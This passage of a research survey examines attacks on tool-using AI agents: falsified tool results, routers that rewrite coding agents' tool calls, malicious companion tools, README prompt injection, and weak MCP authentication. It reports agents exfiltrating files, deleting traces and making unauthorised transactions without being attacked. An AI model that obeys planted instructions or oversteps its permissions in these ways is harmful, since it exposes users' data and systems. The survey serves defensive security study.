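The researchers then gave 90 of the search questions to four more capable models. The override rate in the table is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool.

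| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the average for the other 14 models, but they are still high, and there were too few questions for the differences between the four models to mean much. Other experiments also suggest that stronger models do better but are still not safe. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables intact, so an agent could have checked the results. On 34 numerical tasks in the same agent framework, success fell from 100% to 32% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 100% to 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), one false result on a mathematics problem cut accuracy from 100% to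 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Sonnet 5. Each figure is based on fewer than 30 problems, so the difference between the two models could be chance. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which a tool returned a physically impossible verdict, and none of the models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, questioned it.

None of these experiments covers the newest models, which may well resist false data better. For example, Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade answers but did not test it as an agent.

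Capability seems to help most when a model can check the result itself. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3% of the plausible false calculations but 41.1% of the plausible false search results. However, GPT-5.4-mini adopted the false result 48.8% of the time even though it solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems without a tool.

Some models showed signs of doubt in their reasoning but left them out of their final answers. When the larger Qwen reasoning model adopted a false calculation, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of cases and the correct value in 64.2%, but its final answer carried a warning in only 6.9%. The count of conflicts includes remarks about rounding and formatting, so 96.0% overstates how often the model identified the error. The 64.2% figure is stronger evidence, because in those cases the model gave the user the wrong number even though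 the correct one appeared in its reasoning.

### Why a second look may not help

When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi required each model to reconsider its work before submitting an answer, accuracy returned to 100% for both models. When checking was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, largely because the models often didn't check. However, the researchers falsified at most one tool call per problem, so a model that repeated the call received the true value. They also note that the problems were easy enough to work out mentally.

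Tao and Yin tested how a second stage performs when it receives true data and when the tool falsifies the data again. The second stage either started afresh or reviewed the earlier work, and each method ran twice under each condition on 24 tasks based on public tables. With true data, starting afresh produced the right answer in 48 of 48 attempts, and reviewing the earlier work did so in 47 of 48. When the tool again falsified every version of the needed value, both methods scored 0 of 48. In their larger benchmark, Tao and Yin also found cases where an agent ran a fresh check and still gave the false answer, usually because the check had returned false data.

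Agents can answer less accurately with a persistently falsified tool than with no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received true search results, irrelevant or misleading ones, or none. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 65.8 for answer accuracy with true results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 when every search returned the wrong passages. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7. When only the early results were misleading, Qwen scored 39.1.

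How useful it is to check an API response depends on what the attacker controls. A dishonest weather company can return the same false forecast every time the assistant asks, so repeating the call doesn't help. An outsider who has planted one false web page has less control, because another search may turn up a page that contradicts it. A check is worth little unless it reaches a source the attacker doesn't control.

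### Changing the model's reply

A router can bypass the model's judgement altogether by waiting until the model has answered. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, by Fu, Li and colleagues, examines what happens next in coding agents, which are applications that let a model read and edit a software project and run commands on the developer's computer. The paper divides a model's reply into two parts:

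r = (r_txt, r_act)

Here r_txt is the explanation the developer reads, and r_act contains the tool calls the agent executes. In an honest reply the two agree. For example, the text says that the agent will run the tests, and the tool call runs them. The agent executes r_act whatever r_txt says, so an attacker needs to change only the action. Changing the text as well makes the attack harder for a reader to notice. The researchers defined four levels of intervention:

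| Level | Text | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Substitution | Removed | The attacker's call replaces the model's calls |
| 2. Append | Unchanged | The attacker's call follows the model's calls |
| 3. Polished injection | Rewritten to account for the new action | The attacker's call sits among the model's calls |
| 4. Distribution alignment | Generated anew, together with the action | The attacker's call forms part of the new reply |

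At the second level, the agent does everything the text describes plus one extra action, which a careful reader might notice. At the third level, another language model writes an explanation for the extra action. At the fourth, the router generates a new reply word by word, blending the model's probabilities for an ordinary reply with those for a reply that includes the attacker's call, so there is no join between old and new text. This method requires the model's probabilities, which a router may not have if the provider keeps them private.

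To test these changes, the researchers built SIDEL, a framework that records an agent's normal session, replays it, and alters one reply at a random point. Replaying a recording means differences between runs come from the altered reply, not the model's usual variability. The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, planting bugs, stealing private data and compromising the project's software supply chain. They inserted each call into three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports, giving 1,200 injections per combination of agent and level.

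The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, and measured the defence success rate, which is the share of malicious calls that the agent refused to execute. Without added mitigations, the rate was 0% for all four agents at all four levels. In one run, an agent was fixing a bug in a code-checking program called SQLFluff when it received the altered reply, which contained an instruction to download a script from the internet and run it. The agent did so without triggering any review.

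The 0% in this first test is less surprising given that the researchers had set every agent to approve its own actions, as they say most users do. An agent with approvals switched off will execute any well-formed call. This also explains why the subtler levels had no advantage, since there was no human reviewer to deceive.

Fu and colleagues tested ten permission configurations across the four agents, including restricted and self-reviewing ones, and the defence success rate was 0% in each. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to let the agent read files without changing them, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, and the router adds its call after the model has finished. Automated review failed because the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too. Reviewers that the researchers reached without going through the router did block some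 of the calls, as did lists of approved websites and software packages.

The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a developer would have refused the malicious commands. The difference between the levels should matter most in this mode, because a developer is more likely to question a command that the text never mentions than one with a sensible explanation beside it.

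With Claude Code as the agent and the first level of intervention, changing the model did not affect the defence success rate, which was 0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. A better model might notice the consequences later in the session, but this would not raise the rate, which includes only calls refused before execution.

The agents also continued to complete tasks, though the completion rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with the other two. A developer who judged the agent by whether it fixed the bug would usually have had no reason to suspect the router.

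### From a false response to actual risk

All of these rates start from a response that researchers have already falsified. Someone's actual risk also depends on how often that happens:

chance of harm = chance of a false response × chance of harm once a response is false

The experiments estimate only the last term. Fu and colleagues put one malicious call into every run and used equal numbers of each type to compare them, so the mix was not meant to reflect how often attackers use each type. An agent that blocks no malicious calls may never receive one if its router is honest, but a dishonest router could need only one altered reply in a long session to take over the developer's computer. Finding out how many routers are dishonest requires observing real ones, as decoy studies do.

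## Experiments with requests the model is tricked into sending

An attacker who can only add text to the model's input has to trick the model into writing a harmful tool call, whereas a malicious router can write the call itself.

Suppose the email assistant reads a message in which a stranger tells it to send last month's invoices to a new address. If the model complies, it outputs a `send_email` call whose recipient, subject and body fit the schema. The application attaches the user's OAuth token and sends the request. The mail provider checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and permits sending mail, then delivers the invoices.

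The mail provider's checks don't establish who wanted an email sent. When hostile text tricks the model into sending one, the application is a confused deputy, using the user's authority on behalf of an attacker. The provider receives a valid request from a valid client, so it has little chance of noticing such attacks, let alone counting them. Researchers therefore set up their own applications, plant hostile text and record which calls the model makes.

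### Private data in the arguments

Tool-call arguments are an easy way to extract private data, because the tool's operator normally receives them. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) studies models that choose among tools by different developers when one of the tools is malicious. In the attack, called cross-tool harvesting and polluting (XTHP), the malicious tool gets the model to call it just before or just after a legitimate tool. It then collects data from the task (harvesting) or corrupts the legitimate tool's input or output (polluting).

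The malicious tool attracts these calls by appearing useful for the task. For example, a tool that finds Yahoo financial news needs a company's stock ticker, so the researchers wrote a companion tool for converting company names into tickers. GPT-4o-mini could supply the tickers itself but called the companion anyway. Another companion was presented as a way to check a location before searching for the nearest airport. The description of its argument covered the user's current address as well as the location, and the model supplied both whenever it had the address. Neither companion instructed the model to disobey anyone. The model filled in the argument as described, including an address that the location check did not need.

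The researchers built an analyser called Chord to run the attack automatically. For each legitimate tool, Chord does the following:

1. It has GPT-4o write questions that require the tool, and a malicious companion to run before or after it.
2. It starts a fresh agent for each of five questions and records whether the agent calls the companion. If this happens fewer than three times, Chord rewrites the companion's description and tries again.
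3. It tests whether the companion can harvest data connected with the legitimate tool.
4. It tests whether the companion can corrupt the tool's input or output.

Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from the repositories of LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building LLM applications. They tested 66, leaving out tools that needed a paid account or a complicated setup.

| Result | LangChain (37 tools) | Llama-Index (29 tools) | Total (66 tools) |
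|---|---|---|---|
| Agent called the companion | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Companion harvested data | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Companion polluted data | 22 | 23 | 45 |

About three-quarters of the tools were therefore susceptible to the first step. However, a tool counted as susceptible if the attack worked in just one of five rounds, with the companion running either first or second. Success rates varied widely. For the LangChain tools, the median harvesting rate was 100% when the companion ran first but only 30% when it ran second.

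A tool can be "susceptible" without having a bug, as the Yahoo tool is, because the result depends on the malicious companion's description and on the model that reads it. The experiment starts with that companion already in the pool. Li and colleagues argue that this is realistic because developers import tools in bundles and some repositories do not vet submissions, but they did not measure how often it happens.

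More capable models called the companions more often. GPT-4o called a companion placed before the legitimate tool in 75.2% of attempts, compared with 57.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 25.9% for Llama-4-Scout. The researchers think better models are more likely to recognize how the companion relates to the other tool. That is plausible, but GPT-4o also wrote the companions, which may have given them an advantage with that model. Llama-4-Scout often failed because it produced malformed calls, not because it resisted the attack. All three models are now old, and a newer one might treat a location checker's request for a home address as suspicious. Filters that search for suspicious instructions did little to stop the attack in a test on ten tools, probably because the companions' text contained little that was suspicious.

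### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker can also steal data without getting a malicious tool into the pool. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in README files, which explain how to install and use a software project. They gave 500 such files from public repositories to an agent that could control a computer and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025.

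The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private file reached an outside server. Sending a placeholder or the wrong file counted as a failure. By this standard, the attack worked in up to 85% of cases. Direct commands worked best, while the agent tended to skip suggestions because it treated them as optional.

The agent's caution depended heavily on the channel it was told to use to send the file. In a smaller test with 42 trials of each action, it copied the file to another machine by typed command in 34 trials, uploaded it through an application such as Google Docs in 31, and emailed it in only 8. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky without applying the same caution to other channels. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent that refuses to email a secret would also refuse to upload it.

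Fifteen people also read the altered files, and none identified the planted instructions as an attack. The researchers had asked them to comment on clarity, not security, so a reader looking for attacks might have done better.

### Destructive and unauthorised actions

In the same experiment, the agent deleted a file by typed command in 37 of 42 trials, deleted one through an application in 26, and removed a sent email in 9. In the researchers' scenario, the deletions were meant to hide the theft, for example by removing the uploaded copy. An agent may be less likely to refuse to remove traces of its own actions than to refuse to wipe a customer database, so these rates may not apply to more obviously destructive requests.

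OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether newer models take unauthorised actions. An agent with an ordinary browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra read or posted on the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

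Models can make harmful calls even when no one is attacking them. OpenAI also gave its models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. When the models had a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. An investigator who finds an unwanted payment in a log therefore has to check what the model read beforehand to tell whether an attack caused it.

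### Altered database queries

Some applications let the model write database queries in SQL, the language most databases use. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Castro and colleagues showed that users could make LangChain chatbots write harmful queries. An attacker could also store an instruction in a database record, which the chatbot would read when another user's question led it to that record. The researchers demonstrated such attacks on seven language models, all now outdated.

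Parameterised queries do not help here, because the model writes the whole query. The database receives a valid query with no foreign text in it. Whether the query does damage depends on what the application's database account may read and change.

Developers can give the model a fixed search function instead, which prevents it from writing a command to delete a table. It can still search for the wrong thing. Reco, a security company, planted a false "internal routing note" in a sales record and had an agent running Claude Fable 5 draft a follow-up message. The agent's instructions told it to treat such fields as data and never to follow commands in them. It nevertheless followed the note and looked up an unrelated company:

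```
query_opportunities({"query": "QuantumLeap Technologies"})
```

A salesperson might make the same query for a good reason. The case shows that this kind of attack can still work on a 2026 model, but a single example from a company that sells protection against it is weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

### Forged requests through URL-fetching tools

Many agents have a tool that fetches any web address the model supplies. An attacker can use such a tool for server-side request forgery, with text that causes the model to supply an address inside the company's own network. To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get the response out, such as a second tool call. But some internal services act on a request as soon as it arrives, so an attacker can trigger those actions without seeing the response.

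Li and colleagues cite an auditor's report of a request forgery flaw in LangChain's toolkit for web requests. One of their own experiments suggests another way to forge requests. They wrote a companion tool that offered to check whether web addresses were valid, and agents called it before using other tools that take an address as input. A malicious checker could replace the user's address with an internal one, though the researchers did not test that step. The attack would work only if the fetching tool accepted internal addresses, which a developer can prevent in ordinary code even if the model is tricked.

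### Exhausted quotas and malicious tool code

An attacker who wants to run up a bill can try to make the model repeat a call until the account reaches its quota or budget. Each call may be reasonable on its own, so an application will miss the attack if it checks calls individually without also counting them.

The closest experiment is in *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), but there the tool's own code sends the repeated requests, and the model only has to call the tool once. One of the 13 malicious behaviours studied, "credential abuse", uses stolen API keys to make unauthorised requests, possibly in large numbers. The test required only one successful request to a mock API, so it showed that such a tool can use a stolen key but did not measure how quickly the tool could exhaust a quota.

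The other behaviours include sending files to the attacker, deleting records, planting false entries in the agent's memory and using up the computer's processing time. Many tools run on the user's machine with the agent's permissions, so they can read files that the model never included in a tool call. Careful tool calls by the model do not prevent this. A tool on a remote server has less access because it receives only what the application sends.

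MalTool uses a coding model to write these tools. A verifier runs each one in a controlled environment to check whether it has the intended effect, then compares its structure with that of earlier tools and rejects close copies. The system tries again until a tool passes. Hu and colleagues produced 1,300 malicious tools this way, 100 for each behaviour, and inserted their code into 5,727 real tools. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the malicious one.

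The researchers report a 100% success rate for every behaviour, even with models trained to refuse harmful requests. Because MalTool discards its failures, this rate is less informative than the cost. A working malicious tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents on average with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Existing scanners did not reliably detect the malicious tools. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, flagged 4 of the 2,600 submitted to it. Cisco's MCP Scanner raised very few false alarms and caught 95% of the standalone tools that sent their arguments to a remote server, but it caught none that planted false database records. Hu and colleagues also combined six scanners, counting a warning from any of them as a detection. The combination caught about 74% of the standalone tools and 92% of the altered real ones, but it also flagged about 66% of the harmless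 repositories.

The paper reports an accuracy of 81.4% for the combined scanner. A scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%, because 86% of the test set was malicious.

MalTool and XTHP cover different parts of the same attack. Li and colleagues measured whether a model would call a malicious tool, and Hu and colleagues measured what the tool could do once called. Neither group measured how often users install malicious tools.

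### Success rates on 2026 models

The most useful recent figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that collects prompt injection attacks through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI institutes, describe one of these competitions. Model developers then test new models on attacks from the competitions. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The aims of the attacks included stealing data and making unauthorised payments.

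The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 and several related models. An earlier Decoder article, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, covers a Gray Swan test of a model from late 2025, and an earlier VentureBeat report covers Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (history) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
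| Claude Opus 4.5 (history) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (history) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (history) | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (history) | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
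| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

Each company's newer models are much harder to attack by injection than its older ones. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because the attack sets and safeguards may have differed. Anthropic has also released newer models, including Mythos 5.1, which it described as its most robust so far on the external injection benchmark. It announced another two on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

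Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face, this result would be consistent with attacks succeeding up to about 2% of the time. Attackers do not choose their attacks at random, so the real rate could be higher.

### Why the rates differ

OpenAI reported attacker success rates of 3.77%, 27.0% and 52% against GPT-5.6 Sol in three different tests of hostile text. Since the model was the same in all three, the differences must come largely from the tests.

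These figures differ partly because of the number of attempts. The 3.77% is an average for attacks in OpenAI's own test, while the 27.0% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the 3.77% is not the probability of a breach in real use. The 52% comes from the message board test, which OpenAI repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour.

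Gray Swan's attackers also could not adapt to GPT-6 Astra's weaknesses, because the attacks came from competitions held months before the model's release. A real attacker can rewrite an email until it works, much as Chord rewrites its tool descriptions. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, but these came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used in training, so some of the improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. Gray Swan's test is a better check on whether the improvement carries over to other attacks, and there GPT-6 Astra's attack success rate was also much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

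Researchers also define success differently. Kao and colleagues gave their altered README files to another agent, OpenDevin, which found the private file and issued the correct command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection. They counted this attack as a failure because their main definition of success requires the data to arrive. In a separate simulation, they counted an attack as successful if the model called a function that would leak data, and four older models did so in 46% to 79% of cases. Counting function calls reveals more about the model but is a less direct measure of actual harm.

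The model's task can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Safeguards reduced the success rate against the screen agent after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For a company that connects a model to its mailbox, tests with similar tools and safeguards are therefore more useful than the lowest number in a system card.

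### How small rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, so assuming independence is reasonable for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the chance of success over many.

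The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeeded in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest. The success rate would be 5% whether the attacker tried once or a hundred times. Real models fall between this extreme and one in which the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. Repeated attempts help the attacker most when they differ, because a new approach may succeed where the old one never would.

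The formula can also convert a rate over several attempts into a rate per attempt. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt if every scenario is equally hard. If some are harder than others, the average rate per attempt is higher than 0.6%, though it can't exceed 8.5%.

An attacker can try many targets instead of retrying one. Suppose 1,000 assistants each read the same planted web page, and each has a 0.6% chance of following the page's instructions. The expected number of successes is six, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the assistants use the same model, their responses may be closely correlated, and the page could work on none of them or on a great many.

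## Surveys of deployed plugins, custom GPTs and MCP servers

The laboratory experiments start with a malicious tool or a falsified response already in place. Researchers have also studied how exposed real services are by collecting large numbers of published plugins, custom GPTs and MCP servers, reading their specifications and sending test requests to some of them. The earliest surveys cover OpenAI products that have closed or are about to, so their figures are of historical interest. Later surveys cover MCP servers, which have largely replaced those products.

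### ChatGPT plugins that anyone could call

A ChatGPT plugin consisted of a web API and a manifest, a file that gave the API's address, its login method and the description ChatGPT used to decide when to call it. Developers had to host the manifest at a standard path on the API's domain. OpenAI's rules let users see the plugin's name, description and legal document, but not the API's address or login settings.

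In *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024), Yan, Ren and colleagues collected 1,038 plugins from the plugin store between November 2023 and April 2024. They obtained 368 manifests by taking the web address of each plugin's legal document and replacing the path with the standard one for manifests. They then sent requests to the APIs listed in these manifests from their own computers rather than through ChatGPT. Of the 332 plugins for which they report a result, 173 returned valid data.

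The researchers class all 173 as having broken access control, but most of these cases may be fairly harmless. In 141 of them, the manifest listed the API as needing no authentication, so the developer had left it open on purpose. If such an API serves public weather forecasts, the main risk is that strangers use it for free or overload it. The other 32 are clearer failures because their manifests listed a login requirement, but 24 of the APIs returned data without a login and 8 accepted a verification token included in the manifest.

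OpenAI acknowledged the findings but said that fixing the problems was outside its scope. The researchers did not write to the developers individually because there were so many. When they repeated the requests on April 9, 2024, the last day of the plugin store, 111 of the 173 still returned data. The exposure continued after the store closed. The researchers found 417 of the plugins again as custom GPTs, and 41 of those still had APIs that outsiders could call.

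### What GPT Actions collected

An API with working access controls can still be a privacy problem if it requests more data from the model than it needs. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) studied this in about 119,000 custom GPTs downloaded in May 2024. Only 4.6% of the GPTs used Actions, which connect a GPT to outside APIs, and those GPTs contained 4,592 different Actions.

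An Action's specification describes in ordinary language each value it wants from the model, such as "name of the municipality to search for". The researchers could therefore list the data without running anything, but they first had to sort some 40,000 descriptions into types:

1. Starting from Android's list of data types, three people labelled 1,000 descriptions by hand.
2. For each remaining description, a program found the five most similar labelled examples and gave them to GPT-4o, which chose a category and then a type.
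3. GPT-4o put 35% of the descriptions under "other". A second model proposed new types for these, and the researchers reviewed its proposals. The final list had 145 types in 24 categories.
4. Three reviewers checked about 2,000 randomly chosen results and found that roughly 92% were correct.

About half of the Actions collected five or more items of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. OpenAI prohibited Actions from collecting passwords and API keys, but 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions had one that asked for a security credential. Most of these asked for an API key, and 0.7% asked for a password. Cax TaskPal, a task-planning GPT, asked for the user's name and password and gave OAuth as the reason, although OAuth makes sharing a password unnecessary.

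Wu and colleagues then compared the data each Action collected with its privacy policy. A language model picked out the policy's sentences about data collection and judged whether any of them covered each item, clearly or vaguely. Most types of data were usually missing from the policies. Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy consistent with everything they collected. Among the policies that several Actions shared, 27% were empty and 5.3% were OpenAI's own policy. The true share of consistent Actions is probably slightly higher than 5.8%, because in a manually checked sample, about 13% of the inconsistencies that the automated check flagged were mistakes, and it missed almost no real ones.

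A weather service needs the city even if its privacy policy doesn't mention it, so a missing disclosure does not mean that an Action collected too much. Better evidence of excessive collection comes from GPTs in which two Actions received different amounts of data for the same request. Healthy Chef, a recipe GPT, had one Action for finding recipes and another, Adzedek, for advertising. The recipe Action received the ingredients and dietary preferences, while Adzedek received the user's whole question, including details about the user's health.

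Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, was present in 3.5% of the GPTs that used Actions, or roughly 190 of the 119,000 GPTs in the study. It collected the GPT's name and description, along with keywords from the conversation. Because it was in many GPTs, its operator could have followed one person from a shopping GPT to a travel GPT, though the study did not observe anyone doing so. Of the GPTs with Actions, 91% had only one, so there was usually no second Action whose data an advertiser could collect.

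A list of what Actions request probably includes some Actions that nobody used. Almost 2% of the GPTs with Actions contained "OpenAI Profile", a sample from OpenAI's page for building GPTs, and the researchers think many creators left it in by accident.

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, obtained the specifications differently, by opening GPTs in a browser and intercepting its requests to OpenAI, which contained each Action's specification. This showed what the model could send to an outside API but did not capture the traffic from OpenAI to that API, which never passes through the user's browser. Of 1,568 GPTs with outside services, 738 (47%) collected users' questions or prompts. Wu and colleagues had found that 46.5% of GPTs with Actions collected search queries. The categories are not identical, but the agreement between separate samples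 makes both figures more credible.

Search services normally collect queries, so Wei and colleagues also looked for data that a service did not need. A language model compared each GPT's stated purpose with the data it collected and flagged 18 of 1,293. The researchers then used the flagged GPTs and confirmed that eight collected unnecessary data. Four flags were wrong, and five of the services were unreachable or required a sign-up. Most of the eight collected email addresses, sometimes as an optional field. One that built online résumés asked for a preferred password even though its server generated one, so a user might have disclosed a password they also used for other accounts.

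The eight out of 1,293 is not directly comparable with the 5.8% of Actions with consistent policies, because the two figures measure different things. Eight is also a minimum, since the researchers tested only the GPTs that the model had flagged.

### From GPTs to MCP

Few people can still build the kind of GPT that these studies examined, because OpenAI no longer lets personal accounts create or publish them. According to OpenAI's retirement notice, affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create them on October 26, 2026, and some workspaces can keep their existing GPTs until February 11, 2027. OpenAI revived the word "plugin" on July 9, 2026, when it replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026), a blog post by the co-founder of a company that sells a ChatGPT connection.

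The automation company Zapier had an Action in 5.65% of the GPTs that used Actions in 2024, more than almost any other company. It has since stopped supporting the Action and directs customers to its MCP server, which connects an assistant to more than 9,000 applications. Newer connections can also act with less prompting. Since late September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, supported plugins have been able to start a task when something changes in a connected application. Checking who is calling is therefore more important for an MCP server than it was for most plugins in 2023.

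### How many MCP servers check who is calling

The rules on this changed repeatedly. The table combines the history in Zhou and colleagues' study with the July 2026 revision, which came later.

| Version | Change to the rules for remote servers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirement |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for logins, clients must use a one-time secret, and servers should let new clients register themselves |
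| June 2025 | Clients can look up which authorization server to use, and servers must check that a token is meant for them |
| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves through a document on their developer's website, with self-registration as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Self-registration deprecated but kept for compatibility |

Throughout this period, developers could leave authentication out of their servers entirely. A developer who copied an example from early 2025 could have ended up with a working server that lacked most of the later protections.

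Zhou and colleagues searched for the servers on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
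| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% figure is a poor measure of how much valuable data is exposed. The researchers checked a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one belonged to a company that had meant to use it only internally, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses. The paper does not give the sample size, so readers cannot use it to estimate how many of the 3,233 open servers expose similar data.

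### From open registration to account takeover

OAuth was designed for applications that a service already knows. The developer of a calendar application registers it with Google once, by hand, and receives a client ID. That is impractical for MCP, where any of hundreds of assistants and code editors might connect to any of thousands of servers. Dynamic client registration is the self-registration mentioned in the table, and it works like this:

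1. A program that the server has never dealt with, say a code editor, sends its name and a return address, the place where it wants to receive authorization codes.
2. The server issues a client ID and records the return address with it.
3. The editor opens the server's login page in the user's browser, with the client ID and return address in the link.
4. Once the user approves, the server sends the authorization code to the return address, and the login continues as usual.

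Nothing in the first step proves who is registering. Zhou and colleagues found that 114 of the 119 servers they tested accepted any return address from an anonymous caller. An attacker can take over an account through such a server by registering a client whose return address is on the attacker's own machine, then sending the victim a link to the server's real login page. When the victim logs in and approves, the server sends the code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that grants the victim's access. One affected server gave coding assistants access to a company's records of software errors.

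Unlike in the consent attack described earlier, where an old approval caused the browser to skip the consent page, the victim here sees the page and has to agree. A careful user could notice that something was wrong if the page showed the return address, but 72 of the 119 servers did not show it.

It is debatable whether open registration is a flaw in those 114 servers or in the protocol they followed. A legitimate editor and an attacker send the same kind of request, and the protocol's March 2025 rules recommended accepting such requests. The researchers suggest that servers keep a list of permitted return addresses. This would stop the attack but also block any new cloud-based assistant until someone added it to the list. The replacement introduced in November 2025 partly avoids this trade-off. The client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and return addresses,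 so an attacker can still register a client but cannot easily pass it off as a well-known editor.

### Logins with a second service behind them

Of the 119 servers, 81 used delegated authorization, in which the MCP server obtains access to yet another company's service on the user's behalf. An MCP server for Notion, a program for notes and documents, has to do this before it can read anyone's notes. The user goes through what looks like one login, but there are two:

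1. The assistant asks the MCP server to start a login and supplies its return address.
2. The MCP server forwards the user's browser to Notion's login page, using the server's own client ID. The link includes a field called `state`, which Notion will send back unchanged.
3. The user approves, and Notion sends the MCP server a code along with the `state` value.
4. The MCP server exchanges the code for a Notion token, which it keeps.
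5. The MCP server sends a code of its own to the assistant's return address, and the assistant exchanges it for a token to the MCP server.

Between the second and fifth steps, the MCP server has to keep track of the assistant's return address. The simplest way is to write the address into `state`, and 40 of the 81 servers put routing information there. But `state` travels through the user's browser in a link that anyone can read and edit. An attacker can start a login, replace the return address in `state` with their own, and send the altered link to a victim. The victim sees the other company's real login page, so nothing looks odd. If the MCP server doesn't check that `state` still holds the value it wrote, it sends the final result to the attacker.

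Seven servers accepted an altered address, including one that managed customers' databases. A server can prevent this by keeping the address in its own storage and putting only a random reference number in `state`.

Zhou and colleagues tested for nine kinds of flaw in all:

| Flaw | Servers, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| The server accepts a login without the one-time secret, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
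| The consent page does not show where the code will go | 72 |
| The server sends codes to addresses that differ from the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| The first login uses the one-time secret but the second does not | 12 |
| The server accepts an altered return address inside `state` | 7 |
| A code works more than once | 6 |
| `state` is missing or predictable | 3 |

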